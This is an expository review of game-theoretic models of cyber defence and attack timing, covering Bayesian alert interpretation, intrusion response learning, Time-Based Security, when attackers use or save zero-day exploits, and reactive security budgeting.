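The defender can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if its alert rates are out of date. In one test, Hammar and colleagues change the traffic partway through, so that clients set off high-priority alerts 30% of the time and the attacker does so 80% of the time. A high-priority alert then multiplies the odds of an attack by 2.7 instead of 6. After five in a row, a defender using the old rates would put the chance of an attack at 89%, when it should be 12%. Clients now set off medium-priority alerts 30% of the time and the attacker does so 10% of the time, so a medium-priority alert has become evidence against an attack.

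Hammar and colleagues propose a method called Conjectural Online Learning, in which the defender keeps a list of possible models of the system. At each step, the defender:

1. uses the latest alerts and Bayes' rule to update the probability of each model on the list;
2. picks a model at random according to these probabilities and treats it as true;
3. simulates the game a few steps ahead under that model, assuming a fixed base strategy after that, and takes the action that does best.

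The defender's list of possible models may not include the true one. Hammar and colleagues prove that, if the system stays the same, the probabilities concentrate over time on the models that best fit the defender's observations. In one simulation, the attacker's break-ins always succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates of up to 80%, so its belief moved towards 80%. In other simulations, the defender's costs rose with the distance between its model and the truth. When the number of clients kept changing, the probabilities never settled.

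The method also has a performance guarantee, but it is weak for short lookaheads. The error after looking ahead ℓ steps is at most 2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) times the error of the base strategy, where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.99, this bound is smaller than the base strategy's error only if the defender looks more than about 520 steps ahead. Hammar and colleagues report computing times for lookaheads of one to four steps, where evidence of good performance has to come from experiments.

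The method was tested on an emulated network of 64 servers against two versions of Snort, one that blocked traffic setting off high-priority alerts and one that did the same for medium-priority alerts. The new method blocked about as little client traffic as the first and about as much attack traffic as the second, and it adjusted when the traffic changed. However, the list of models contained exactly the two sets of alert rates used in the test, so the defender only had to recognise which one applied. The attacker also attacked at every step, whatever the defender did. The test therefore shows that the defender can keep up with a change it has anticipated, but not how it would handle an unexpected one.

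### Resetting industrial control systems

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) consider a defender who must also decide what to reset. Operational technology (OT) is the equipment that monitors and controls industrial processes. Their emulated plant has two water tanks and three computers that staff use to supervise the tanks. The attacker starts in the office network, breaks into one of these computers, learns how it controls the tanks, and tampers with the tanks.

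The defender sees only how many packets pass between parts of the network, and normal work produces packets too. In each 30-second step, it can do nothing, reset a computer for a penalty of 2, reset a tank's controls for a penalty of 3, or reset everything for a penalty of 12. A reset changes the machine's address and passwords, which shuts the attacker out. The defender also takes a penalty in each step of 10 for a tank being tampered with, 1.5 for a computer the attacker has broken into, and 3.5 for a computer where the attacker has learned the controls.

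Le and Stadler wrote three attackers. One takes the shortest route to the tanks, another explores the network first, and the third avoids components the defender has recently reset and looks for another path. The last-move attacker in FlipIt instead targets a machine that has just had a scheduled update. After an emergency reset, though, an attacker has reason to think the defender is watching that machine.

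The best learned defender used reinforcement learning and took an estimate of the attacker's progress as input. Against all three attackers, it had lower costs than a threshold rule and came close to a defender that could see everything. A version that received only the latest packet counts did worse, and giving it the last four sets of counts did not help.

The result doesn't conflict with the theorem about thresholds, because the theorem covers a single hidden yes-or-no state and the plant has several components in various stages of attack. The threshold rule in this test was also crude. It compared the expected cost of one step with a limit based on the cost of a reset. If the limit equals the reset cost of 2, the rule never resets a computer that the attacker has broken into but not yet studied, because that intrusion costs only 1.5 per step, even though it costs 3 over two steps. A threshold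 that allowed for future losses would have been a stronger baseline.

The third attacker adapts to individual resets, but it follows a fixed rule and doesn't learn the defender's strategy. Le and Stadler trained and tested the defender against the same three attackers, so their results don't describe an equilibrium. They also assume that resets take effect immediately, and they leave the safety of resetting a running plant to later work.

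### Whether the response comes in time

Even a correct decision is useless if it comes too late. Time-Based Security, which Schwartau introduced informally in 1999, compares how long an attack takes to succeed (protection time) with how long the defender takes to discover it (detection time) and then restore the system (reaction time). If detection begins as soon as the attack does, the defender can stop the attack when detection time plus reaction time is less than protection time.

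Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, turn the idea into a game in the style of FlipIt. The defender checks the system at fixed intervals and resets it only after finding an intrusion, which combines scheduled checks with emergency resets. The attacker also moves at fixed intervals. They pessimistically assume that a check can't detect an attack in progress, so a long protection time delays the attacker but doesn't defeat it.

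Let *p*, *d* and *r* be the protection, detection and reaction times, and let the defender check every *x* units of time and the attacker strike every *a*. If checks are frequent enough, the defender has control for a share of the time equal to

1 − (*x*/2 + *d* + *r*)/*a*

With frequent checks, the share doesn't depend on protection time, so the defender should spend money on faster detection and reaction. The best interval between checks is √(2*a* × cost of a check), the same square-root rule as for a fixed patching schedule. If checks are rare, the share is (*a*/2 + *p*)/*x*, which doesn't depend on detection or reaction time, so the defender should make attacks slower instead.

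Farhang and Grossklags give a numerical example in which protection takes 3 units of time, detection 10 and reaction 1. A check costs 5, a reset 10 and an attack 0.5. They report an equilibrium in which the attacker moves every 14.9 units of time and the defender checks every 28.9.

By the paper's own formulas, the defender in this example would do better by never checking. In each window of 28.9 units, it has control for 14.9/2 + 3 = 10.45 units, or 36% of the time, and a check and a reset together cost 15. Its payoff is therefore about −0.16, compared with 0 for never checking. The analysis assumes that the defender's payoff falls as checks become very rare, but this is true only if a check and a reset together cost less than the value of the control they gain. The attacker could also do slightly better by moving every 14 units. If a reset cost 2 instead of 10, checking at the same intervals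 would be worthwhile, with a payoff of about 0.12.

Farhang and Grossklags also looked for real values of the three times in the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of 5,856 incident reports up to 2016. Of these, 1,795 involved hacking or malware, and only 150 of those gave an exact discovery time. The average discovery time was 198 days, raised by a few very long cases, including one of six years. Defenders discovered about a third of the attacks within 60 days and 72% within 198 days.

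The 58 usable containment times averaged about 10 days. They are hard to interpret because the database measures containment time from the break-in, while many people who filed reports seem to have counted from the discovery. Only five incidents had an exact time for the data theft, which is the nearest thing to protection time.

| Start of incident | Time until data left | Time until discovery |
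|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 2 days | "days" |
| July 2011 | 7 days | 10 days |
| July 2013 | 2 days | 15 days |
| November 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| April 2015 | 2 months | 1 year |

In the four cases with exact figures for both theft and discovery times, the data was stolen well before the attack was discovered. But the database consists mainly of successful attacks, so it leaves out most of those that defenders stopped in time and can't show how often they do so. Farhang and Grossklags call the timing data insufficient for firm conclusions. Still, the figures suggest that many emergency updates come too late to prevent the theft, so their main benefit is to prevent further losses.

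### Alarms that an attacker sets off on purpose

An attacker might deliberately set off a false alarm, since a useless response hurts the defender. None of the models covered here includes this tactic. In Hammar and Stadler's game, the alerts depend only on whether an intrusion is under way, so an attacker outside the network can't affect them. In Le and Stadler's, the attacker's actions change the traffic, but none of the three attackers uses this to provoke resets. The defender in Time-Based Security has no alarms, only checks.

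The payoffs suggest that this omission matters. In Hammar and Stadler's game, a defender who uses all seven responses when there is no intrusion loses about 5.2 in total, and the attacker gains the same amount. The attacker in this game can only wait for clients to set off enough false alarms. An attacker who could also trigger false alarms would have a reason to do so whenever it lost less by triggering them than the defender lost by responding.

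A defender who expected such tricks would have to treat each alert as weaker evidence. If deliberate noise raised the rate of false high-priority alerts in the first example from 5% to 15%, each alert would only double the odds of an attack. The defender would then need eight alerts in a row instead of four to reach a 20% belief that an attack was under way. An attacker could use that delay to hide a real intrusion, even if the defender never responded to a false alarm.

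## Using an exploit now or saving it

An attacker who uses an exploit may lose it, because a defender who spots the attack may respond with an emergency patch. The attacker must therefore decide whether the current target is worth that risk. Saving the exploit is also risky, because someone else may find the same flaw and the defender may fix it in a scheduled patch before the attacker uses the exploit.

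### Stakes, stealth and persistence

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this decision for attackers such as governments, which may hold zero-day exploits for flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Each year the attacker learns the current stakes, *s*, or what it would gain by using the exploit that year. It knows only how likely each level of stakes is in future years.

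The exploit's stealth, *S*, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker uses it now. Its persistence, *P*, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker leaves it unused. Both also depend on the target, since a vigilant target lowers stealth and one that keeps up with patches lowers persistence.

The attacker strikes whenever the stakes reach a threshold *T*. *G*(*T*) is the average of the stakes that reach it, and *w* is what a gain next year is worth relative to the same gain now. The value of the exploit, *V*, is then

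*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × (*G*(*T*) + *wSV*) + Pr(*s* < *T*) × *wPV*

In a year with high enough stakes, the attacker gains *G*(*T*) on average and keeps the exploit with probability *S*. In any other year it gains nothing and keeps the exploit with probability *P*. An exploit that survives is worth *V* again, discounted by *w*. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / (1 − *wP* + *w*(*P* − *S*) × Pr(*s* ≥ *T*))

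and the attacker chooses the *T* that makes *V* largest. The same equation gives a simple test. At stakes *s*, striking is worth *s* + *wSV* and waiting is worth *wPV*, so the attacker should strike when

*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the exploit, which is the extra chance of losing it times what it would be worth next year. High stealth lowers this loss and high persistence raises it. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate both effects with stakes that are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. When persistence is 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. When stealth stays at half of persistence, raising persistence from 0.1 to 1 raises the best threshold from 1 to 4.

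### What each kind of patching changes

Axelrod and Iliev don't distinguish scheduled from emergency patching, but the two kinds seem to affect different probabilities in their model. Scheduled patching mainly lowers persistence, because it can close a flaw that nobody has yet attacked. Emergency patching after an observed attack mainly lowers stealth.

With the same die-like stakes and *w* = 0.9, *S* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.9, an attacker that strikes at stakes of 3 or more does so in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average per strike, so the exploit is worth 3/(0.19 + 0.24) ≈ 6.98. No other threshold does better. The table compares this with the attacker's best reply to each kind of patching. The last two columns give averages over the exploit's lifetime.

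| Patching | *S* | *P* | Attacker strikes at stakes of | Value of exploit | Attacks per exploit | Stakes per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3 or more | 6.98 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| More scheduled patching | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 or more | 6.36 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| More emergency patching | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4 or more | 4.55 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 or more | 3.99 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

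When persistence falls to 0.6, the attacker strikes at every chance. It makes slightly more attacks and starts sooner, but the attacks are milder on average. The exploit is then worth 6.36, compared with 5.77 if the attacker had kept its old threshold of 3, so adapting recovers about half of what the attacker would otherwise have lost.

When stealth falls to 0.1, the attacker becomes more patient. It makes about half as many attacks, and the average attack is more severe because the mild ones disappear. The gravest attacks, those at stakes of 6, also become less common, falling from an average of 0.45 per exploit to 0.33, the same as under more scheduled patching.

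Total harm, the number of attacks multiplied by their average stakes, is a fairer basis for comparing the two policies than the number of attacks alone. Scheduled patching raises the number of attacks per exploit from 1.8 to 2.0 but reduces total harm. Total harm per exploit falls from 8.2 with neither policy to 7.0 with scheduled patching, 5.0 with emergency patching and 4.1 with both.

The example probably understates the benefit of scheduled patching, because a routine update closes a flaw whether or not someone has used it. If stealth falls from 0.5 to 0.33, in the same proportion as persistence, the attacker strikes at stakes of 2 or more and the exploit is worth about 5.05. Total harm then falls to 5.4, so scheduled patching does nearly as much good as emergency patching.

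An absence of attacks is weak evidence of safety when rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. If the six equally likely stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an attacker with the same starting values strikes only at 16 or 32. Cutting stealth to 0.1 leaves that threshold at 16, but cutting persistence to 0.6 lowers it to 2. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low.

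### How much a firm can lower persistence

A firm's update schedule affects persistence only after a patch exists. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone else will find the flaw and the vendor will release a fix within the year, at a random time. If the firm installs the fix at once, persistence over that year is 0.60. If it takes a month, persistence is 0.63, and if it takes six months, 0.80. A firm that already updates monthly therefore gains little against a zero-day exploit by updating weekly. If a patch for the flaw has already been published, however, the exploit lasts until the firm's next update.

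The chance that someone else finds the flaw matters more, and the evidence on it conflicts. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study of the Chrome and Firefox browsers in which only 3% to 5% of flaws were independently rediscovered within three years. That would put persistence close to 1. Johnson and colleagues cite research by Ozment that found rediscovery was common in the OpenBSD operating system.

Rediscovery has probably become more likely since then. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a blogger whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before a public patch was available. A 2026 article in IT Brief New Zealand argues that AI shortens the useful life of a secret flaw and so pushes attackers to use it sooner. In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev predicted the same effect from the growing trade in zero-day exploits. They expected more searching to lower persistence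 and thresholds, bring attacks forward and reduce the price of each exploit. Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that the US government must change how it decides which flaws to keep for its own operations, because so many are being found with AI.

Data on exploitation are consistent with early use but don't measure attackers' thresholds for using an exploit rather than saving it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites a count of 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025, about 29% of which were under attack on or before the day they entered the CVE catalogue. Such counts omit exploits that attackers are still saving and those that nobody has noticed,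 which are the ones with the highest persistence and stealth.

### Four cases and a rival model

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four cases, including the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet relied on four zero-day exploits, so a patch for any of them could have weakened it. Its designers hid it so well that it escaped detection for 17 months. Low persistence and high stealth both favour early use, and the attackers apparently used Stuxnet as soon as they could.

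An attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, attributed to Iran, reached 30,000 workstations. Defenders noticed it promptly and cleaned it up within four days. Given this low stealth, the attackers should have waited, but they struck in haste soon after Stuxnet was discovered. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the haste to high stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show that it was not passive.

The third case is Chinese espionage against US firms, which China denies. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the spies expected low persistence or that some targets were slow to notice. In the fourth case, which is not a cyberattack, China halted exports of rare-earth metals in 2010 during a dispute with Japan, and importers responded by investing in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev think China used this leverage too early.

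These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Nobody measured stealth, persistence or stakes beforehand, and anyone who chooses the stakes afterwards can explain almost any timing. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, explain the same four cases with a different model. They object that "stakes" is too vague to measure and that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's. They also object that Axelrod and Iliev leave out losses that follow exposure, such as the diplomatic harm after Germany learned of the alleged bugging of its chancellor's phone. Axelrod and Iliev do say that such losses should be subtracted from gains, but their numerical examples include none.

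In Paulson and Griffin's model, an attacker collects a gain in each period while the exploit stays hidden and suffers a loss in each period after exposure. If gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should strike at once or never. For example, an attacker with a stealth of 0.4 who loses 2 in every period after exposure should strike only if the gain is at least about 11 per period. Losses after exposure can therefore deter an attacker altogether, which can't happen in the threshold model unless stakes can be negative.

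Paulson and Griffin also let gains rise and fall at random in 10,000 simulated runs. When gains moved in steps of 5, the best time to strike was usually the last period, but when they moved in steps of 50, it was much earlier. They picked the best time in each run after seeing the whole run, so the results don't show when an attacker who can't see future gains should strike.

### When the defender relaxes

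In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the stakes change for reasons outside the contest, whereas in Johnson and colleagues' game, the defender's level of protection determines when an exploit is worth most. In their example, Microsoft announced years in advance that support for Windows XP would end in April 2014, and security professionals expected attackers to save exploits for that date.

In each period, attackers discover some number of flaws and decide how long to hold each one. An unused exploit becomes useless in each period with probability λ = 1 − *P*, because someone else has found and fixed the flaw. The defender spends *d* on protection, and an exploit does *R*/*d* damage, where *R* is a constant.

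Suppose that attackers never wait and discover *n* flaws in a period. The defender minimises *d* + *nR*/*d* by spending √(*nR*). If discoveries are going to fall, the defender will spend less later and an exploit will do more damage. An attacker that waits one period gains from this relaxation but loses the exploit with probability λ. Waiting is not worthwhile as long as

(discoveries next period) ÷ (discoveries now) ≥ (1 − λ)²

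With a persistence of 0.9, attackers have a reason to save exploits only if discoveries fall by more than 19% in a period. With a persistence of 0.6, the threshold is 64%. A defender whose software is attracting less attention from attackers can therefore cut spending much faster if vendors or outside researchers keep finding and fixing flaws. If λ is zero, any fall in discoveries gives attackers a reason to wait.

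In equilibrium, attackers can't all be certain to wait. Nobody has any saved exploits in the first period, so if every attacker planned to wait, the defender would spend nothing, and an immediate attack would do the most damage. For the version of the game with separate periods, Johnson and colleagues prove that if attackers may discover flaws in every period, they can wait in equilibrium only as part of a mixed strategy. They did not work out these mixed equilibria. Each exploit works only once in their game, so the game has no equivalent of stealth, and the defender can't respond to an attack with an emergency patch.

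### When an attack gives the exploit away

A victim who records an attack may be able to copy the exploit as well as block it. In *How Shall We Play a Game?*, Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues analyse a game between two players who both run vulnerable computers and may both discover the same flaw. A player who knows of the flaw can attack, save the exploit or publish a patch. Attacking gives the opponent a chance to reconstruct the exploit and send it back. Publishing a patch lets the opponent work out the flaw after some delay, and each player needs time to patch all its machines.

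Bao and colleagues prove that once one player has published a patch, the other should attack as soon as it has an exploit and continue until the patching is complete. The threshold model leads to the same conclusion. After publication, the exploit stops working as targets patch, whether or not the attacker uses it, so *P* is hardly higher than *S* and using the exploit now barely lowers the chance that it will work later.

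Before a patch is published, the risk that an opponent will copy an exploit and use it in return can keep both players from attacking. In one example, player 1 finds flaws easily but has more to lose, and player 2 copies 90% of the exploits that player 1 uses. Both do best by publishing a patch as soon as they find the flaw. If neither could copy exploits, both would attack until the end of the game. If player 2 were slower to patch, player 1 would attack, because some of player 2's machines would still be vulnerable after player 1 had finished patching its own. In another example, a player does best by publishing the patch and attacking two rounds later, when its own machines are safe but its opponent's are still vulnerable. Fast emergency patching therefore protects a defender and can also make it safer for that defender to attack.

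Bao and colleagues tested their method on data from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest in which programs found, exploited and patched flaws without human help. They recalculated the score of Shellphish, the third-place team, which had attacked and patched as soon as it could. With the new strategy, its score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, enough for second place and another $250,000 in prize money. In a test on the final rounds, the new strategy also withdrew some patches once it was clear how much they reduced the programs' availability. The calculation held the other teams' actions fixed, so it doesn't show how the strategy would do against opponents who responded.

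### Attackers who avoid new work

The models so far assume that the attacker already has an exploit. Criminals who attack large numbers of computers have to build or buy new exploits, and they may prefer to keep using old ones. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that the high fixed cost of a new exploit explains why these attackers adopt few new exploits, and do so slowly.

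As a simplified example, suppose an exploit earns $100,000 a year when it is new, and its income falls as owners patch their machines. After one year, 63% of the machines are patched. A new exploit costs $20,000 and works on all the machines again. The attacker should replace the old exploit when its current income falls to the long-run average profit, which happens after about 10 months, when both are about $44,000 a year. If the new exploit cost $40,000, the attacker would wait about 16 months. When the best interval between exploits is short, it follows the same square-root rule as the defender's update schedule, with the cost of an exploit in place of the cost of an update.

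If owners patched twice as fast, an attacker who pays $20,000 for each exploit would replace it about every 8 months instead of every 10, and its average profit would fall to about $25,000. Faster patching would bring the next exploit forward a little but reduce the attacker's profit much more. If AI reduced the cost of an exploit to $2,000 and owners patched at the original speed, the attacker would replace its exploit about every two and a half months.

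Allodi and colleagues derive the delay differently, considering only the next exploit and treating the number of additional machines it can reach as fixed. Under those assumptions, income from the old exploit doesn't depend on when the new one arrives, so the attacker would do best to build the new one immediately or never. They get a finite delay by adding a condition for when the attacker stops postponing. Their data are therefore better evidence that development costs cause delay than that their formula is correct.

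The data come from the security company Symantec, which recorded attacks on more than a million computers for up to three years. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's subtitle are 2,324,500 observations, each giving a pair of successive attacks, the time between them and the number of machines that received both. There were only 1,573 distinct signatures, the patterns that identify an attack, and Allodi and colleagues dropped 112 of them because they matched more than one flaw.

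In every category of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. A second attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. Attacks on two different flaws in the same software version were generally rare. The apparent exception, Internet Explorer, was due to one pair of flaws with almost identical exploit code, so the second exploit took almost no effort to make. Results for server software were mixed.

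Allodi and colleagues also estimated how the number of machines attacked varied with the features of the second attack, adjusting for country and user type.

| Feature of the second attack | Change in machines attacked |
|---|---|
| Each additional year after the first attack | 9% fewer |
| Flaw that is easy to exploit | 37% fewer |
| Flaw with a severe impact | 27% more |
| Flaw more severe than the previous one | 19% fewer |

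The directions match their predictions. They expected fewer victims for an easily exploited flaw because a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to cover its cost. The evidence is indirect because the data don't include attackers' costs or income, and the estimates explain only about 13% of the variation. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, such as a shortage of people able to write exploits. The data also predate 2014 and cover only attacks that Symantec's products recognised, so they provide little evidence about zero-day exploits or attackers with today's tools.

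Allodi and colleagues suggest that a defender can sometimes block the one popular exploit with a filtering rule instead of updating the software. This works for a single firm that mass attackers don't notice. If most firms did it, the old exploit would stop earning money and attackers would have a reason to pay for a new one, perhaps for another flaw in the same version. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) examines how attackers change which exploits they develop when many defenders share a patching rule.

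### Spare exploits, unknown stakes and missed patches

The threshold model assumes that an attacker who loses its exploit has nothing left. If the attacker instead has a 50% chance each year of obtaining another, losing one matters much less. With *S* = 0.1 and *P* = 0.9, the attacker strikes at stakes of 2 or more instead of 4 or more. It would also strike at 2 or more with *S* = 0.5, so emergency patching no longer makes this attacker wait for higher stakes. Emergency patching still helps the defender, because the attacker spends more time without an exploit.

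Several models allow for more than one exploit. In *CyGym* (2025), a simulation framework for security games, the defender may not know how many zero-day exploits the attacker has, and each one becomes known once the attacker uses it. In *A Two-Period Game Theoretic Model of Zero-Day Attacks with Stockpiling* (2020), an attacker can make exploits now and store them, or make them later. It stockpiles only if the cost now is at most the later cost times the discount factor times the share of their value that stored exploits keep. With a discount factor of 0.9, exploits must be at least 19% cheaper to make now if they keep 90% of their value in storage, and at least 46% cheaper if they keep 60%. Patching that makes stored exploits lose value therefore discourages stockpiling as well as waiting to use an exploit.

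In *HackAttack* (Ferragut, Brady and colleagues, 2016), two players compete for ten computers. Each starts with four exploits and may gain more. A player can patch only against exploits it owns, so noticing an attack doesn't allow the victim to block it. Bao and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that a victim who detects an attack can copy the exploit. The less a defender can learn from an attack, the closer an exploit's stealth stays to its persistence and the less emergency patching can do.

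Waiting also makes sense only if the attacker can tell when the stakes are high. An attacker who can't should use the exploit at every chance. The same is true if the stakes never change, which Axelrod and Iliev suggest is the case for criminals who sell stolen card details. In the worked example, lower persistence has no effect on such an attacker, because it never leaves the exploit unused, but lower stealth has its full effect, reducing the value of the exploit from 6.36 to 3.85. Because the model moves in yearly steps, it also leaves out the choice of when to attack within a year, such as just after an update.

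Cutting stealth to 0.1 assumes that nearly every target installs the emergency patch. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that about 30% of published flaws still had no patch after a month, and Allodi and colleagues cite another that patching 90% of vulnerable machines can take more than six months. If an attacker uses one exploit against many targets and only half of them install the emergency patch, average stealth is 0.3 rather than 0.1. The attacker then strikes at stakes of 3 or more, as it did before emergency patching increased, and the exploit is worth 5.45 instead of 4.55. The targets that remain vulnerable are the ones that patch slowly, so the attacker has even less reason to save the exploit the next time.

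## Defenders and attackers who learn as they play

A defender rarely knows at the outset what attackers want, what an attack costs them or how they will get in, and learns these things mostly from the attacks themselves. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) prove that a defender who only reacts can do almost as well as one who plans ahead with full knowledge of the system, provided that the reactive defender learns from all past attacks and doesn't overreact to the last one. They dispute the usual advice to fix weaknesses before anyone uses them, which fits security managers' tendency to regard reacting to attacks as a poor way to run a defence.

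### Learning from every attack so far

Their model is a map of the ways into a system. Each point is a state, such as the attacker controlling the web server, and each route between points is a step, such as moving from the web server to the database behind it. The attacker follows a path along these routes and earns a reward at each point reached. The defender divides a fixed budget *B* among the routes. Spending *d* on a route makes the attacker pay *d*/*w* to use it, where *w* is larger for routes that are harder to defend.

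In each round the defender divides its budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which routes the attacker used. The defender never learns the rewards and knows nothing about routes that nobody has used. The attacker need not be rational.

The defender keeps a score *S* for each route, which rises by 1/*w* whenever an attack uses that route. It gives every known route a share of the budget proportional to (1/β)^*S*, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is very small, nearly all the budget goes to the route with the highest score. If β is close to 1, the budget shifts slowly. Barth and colleagues bring β closer to 1 as attacks accumulate, so each attack shifts the budget less than the one before.

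Suppose a defender has a budget of 10 and two routes with *w* = 1, each leading to something worth 8 to an attacker. If the defender always moves the whole budget to the route attacked last, an attacker who alternates between routes gains 8 every time at no cost. A fixed even split costs the attacker 5 per attack and leaves a profit of 3. Under the learning rule, the less attacked route still has about 47% of the budget after 100 alternating attacks, and the attacker's profit is between 3 and 3.3 per attack.

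A feint doesn't help the attacker either. If it strikes one route 100 times to draw the defender's budget there and then strikes the other route 100 times, most of the later attacks cost it almost nothing, but it paid 10 for nearly every earlier attack. It averages a little less than 3 over all 200 attacks.

The general result compares the learning defender with any fixed division of the budget, including the best one for the attacks that actually happened. With *N* routes and *T* attacks, the attacker's average profit against the learner is higher by at most

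*B*√(ln *N* / 2*T*) + *B*(ln *N* + *m*)/*T*

where *m* is the average of 1/*w*. With ten routes and *w* = 1, that is 14% of the budget after 100 attacks and 3.7% after 1,000. The number of routes matters little: with 1,000 routes, the second figure is still only 6.7%.

A similar theorem covers the attacker's return, which is its reward divided by its cost. The return against the learner approaches the return against the best fixed plan. With ten routes, two of them leading in from outside, the two returns are guaranteed to be within 10% of each other only after about 94,000 attacks. This is a worst-case figure, and the learner gets close much sooner against the alternating attacker above. Barth and colleagues also construct a case in which the best fixed plan slightly beats every reactive rule.

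The rival in these theorems knows the whole map, but it must keep a single division of the budget or, in an extension, change it only a fixed number of times.

### Where reacting wins and where it fails

The reactive defender can do better than a planner who misjudges the attacker. Suppose the attacker cares about one of ten databases and the planner can't tell which. The planner has to spread the budget over all ten, so the attacker's return is ten times what it would be if the planner knew which one. The reactive defender sees where the attacks go and moves the budget there.

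A planner also has to guess how attackers measure success. With a budget of 9 and two targets worth 1 and 10, the best plan against an attacker who wants the largest profit is to spend all 9 on the larger target, which leaves a profit of 1 on either. But an attacker who wants the highest return on spending will take the undefended target, where that return is infinite. The same learning rule has guarantees against both kinds of attacker.

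The learning rule gives no budget to a route that nobody has used, so the first attack on that route meets no defense. A firm can tolerate this if it loses some card numbers, but a firm destroyed by a single attack has no chance to apply what it learned. Barth and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to systems where no single loss is catastrophic. A firm could still protect its few indispensable systems in advance and let the rule distribute the rest of its budget.

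The defender must also notice the attacks. In the two-route example, a defender that never notices attacks on the second route never defends it, and the attacker gains 8 each time. Missing only some attacks is nearly as bad. Suppose the defender notices every attack on the first route but only one in five on the second. The attacker can then attack the second route five times for each attack on the first without the second ever looking more dangerous, which raises the attacker's average profit per attack from 3 to about 6.3. Defenders often take months to discover an intrusion, so this is probably the more common failure.

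The other two premises are that the defender can move its budget freely, as when a manager reassigns staff from firewalls to databases, and that the attacker's cost rises smoothly with the defender's spending. A single patch doesn't raise that cost smoothly, because it does nothing until someone installs it and then closes the flaw completely. Barth and colleagues say they chose not to study the contest patch by patch. Their theorems therefore support using past attacks to decide where staff spend their time, but they don't settle whether to make an emergency patch after a particular attack.

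Their practical recommendations are monitoring, a testing laboratory that can release patches quickly once attackers start using a flaw, and a budget based on all previous attacks, with older ones counting exponentially less. In the rule they analyse, an attack from five years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. Discounting older attacks makes sense when attackers change their habits, but the bounds above don't cover it.

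### Learning when to move in FlipIt

In FlipIt, players compete for control of a resource without seeing each other's moves, and each move lowers the player's score, so a player has to learn when to act. *QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) presents a program that learns this by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Each time the program moves, it finds out when its opponent last moved, as a last-move attacker does, but it starts with no knowledge of how the opponent plays.

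Time runs in ticks, and at each tick the program moves or waits. Its situation, or state, is the number of ticks since the opponent's last known move, the number since its own last move, or both. The rewards are:

- 0 for waiting;
- −*k*, the cost of a move, for moving when it already has control;
- (ρ − *k*)/*c* for taking control, where ρ is the opponent's average gap between moves, which the program can estimate by moving often at the start, and *c* is a scaling constant.

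The reward for taking control ignores how long that control lasts, because the program can't observe this when it moves. Oakley and Oprea chose a constant reward after others that seemed more natural caused problems. Rewarding moves made soon after the opponent's, for example, works against a periodic opponent but not against one with exponentially distributed gaps between moves.

QFlip provably learns the best reply to an opponent who moves every δ ticks, which is to move one tick after each of the opponent's moves, as long as *k* is less than δ and QFlip considers only immediate rewards. Moving in any of the first δ ticks after the opponent's last known move always earns −*k*, so QFlip learns to avoid each of those ticks after one try. Moving on tick δ + 1 always earns a positive reward, so after one try QFlip keeps choosing that tick, apart from random experiments that die out over time.

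In the main experiment, the opponent moved every 50 ticks and a move cost 25. QFlip could earn at most 0.48 per tick, by holding control for 49 of every 50 ticks and paying for one move. It came close to this within 8,000 ticks (160 opponent moves) when it experimented little, but took 64,000 ticks (1,280 moves) when it experimented a lot. Against a defender who patches monthly, even the faster version would need over 13 years, whereas an attacker who already knows that the schedule is monthly needs to see only one update to predict the next. Learning from scratch is practical only where moves are frequent or the attacker can practise on a copy of the system.

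The program became less reliable when it also gave weight to future rewards. Without random experiments, 19 of 50 runs ended with a clearly inferior strategy, but none did when the program experimented a moderate amount.

Against an opponent whose moves were separated by exponentially distributed gaps, QFlip learned to move at the interval that the formula for memoryless updates gives. With gaps averaging 100 ticks, learning took about 16,000 ticks when each move took little off the player's score and up to 4 million when each move took off a lot, because the best interval was then 389 ticks and the program had to try many longer and shorter ones.

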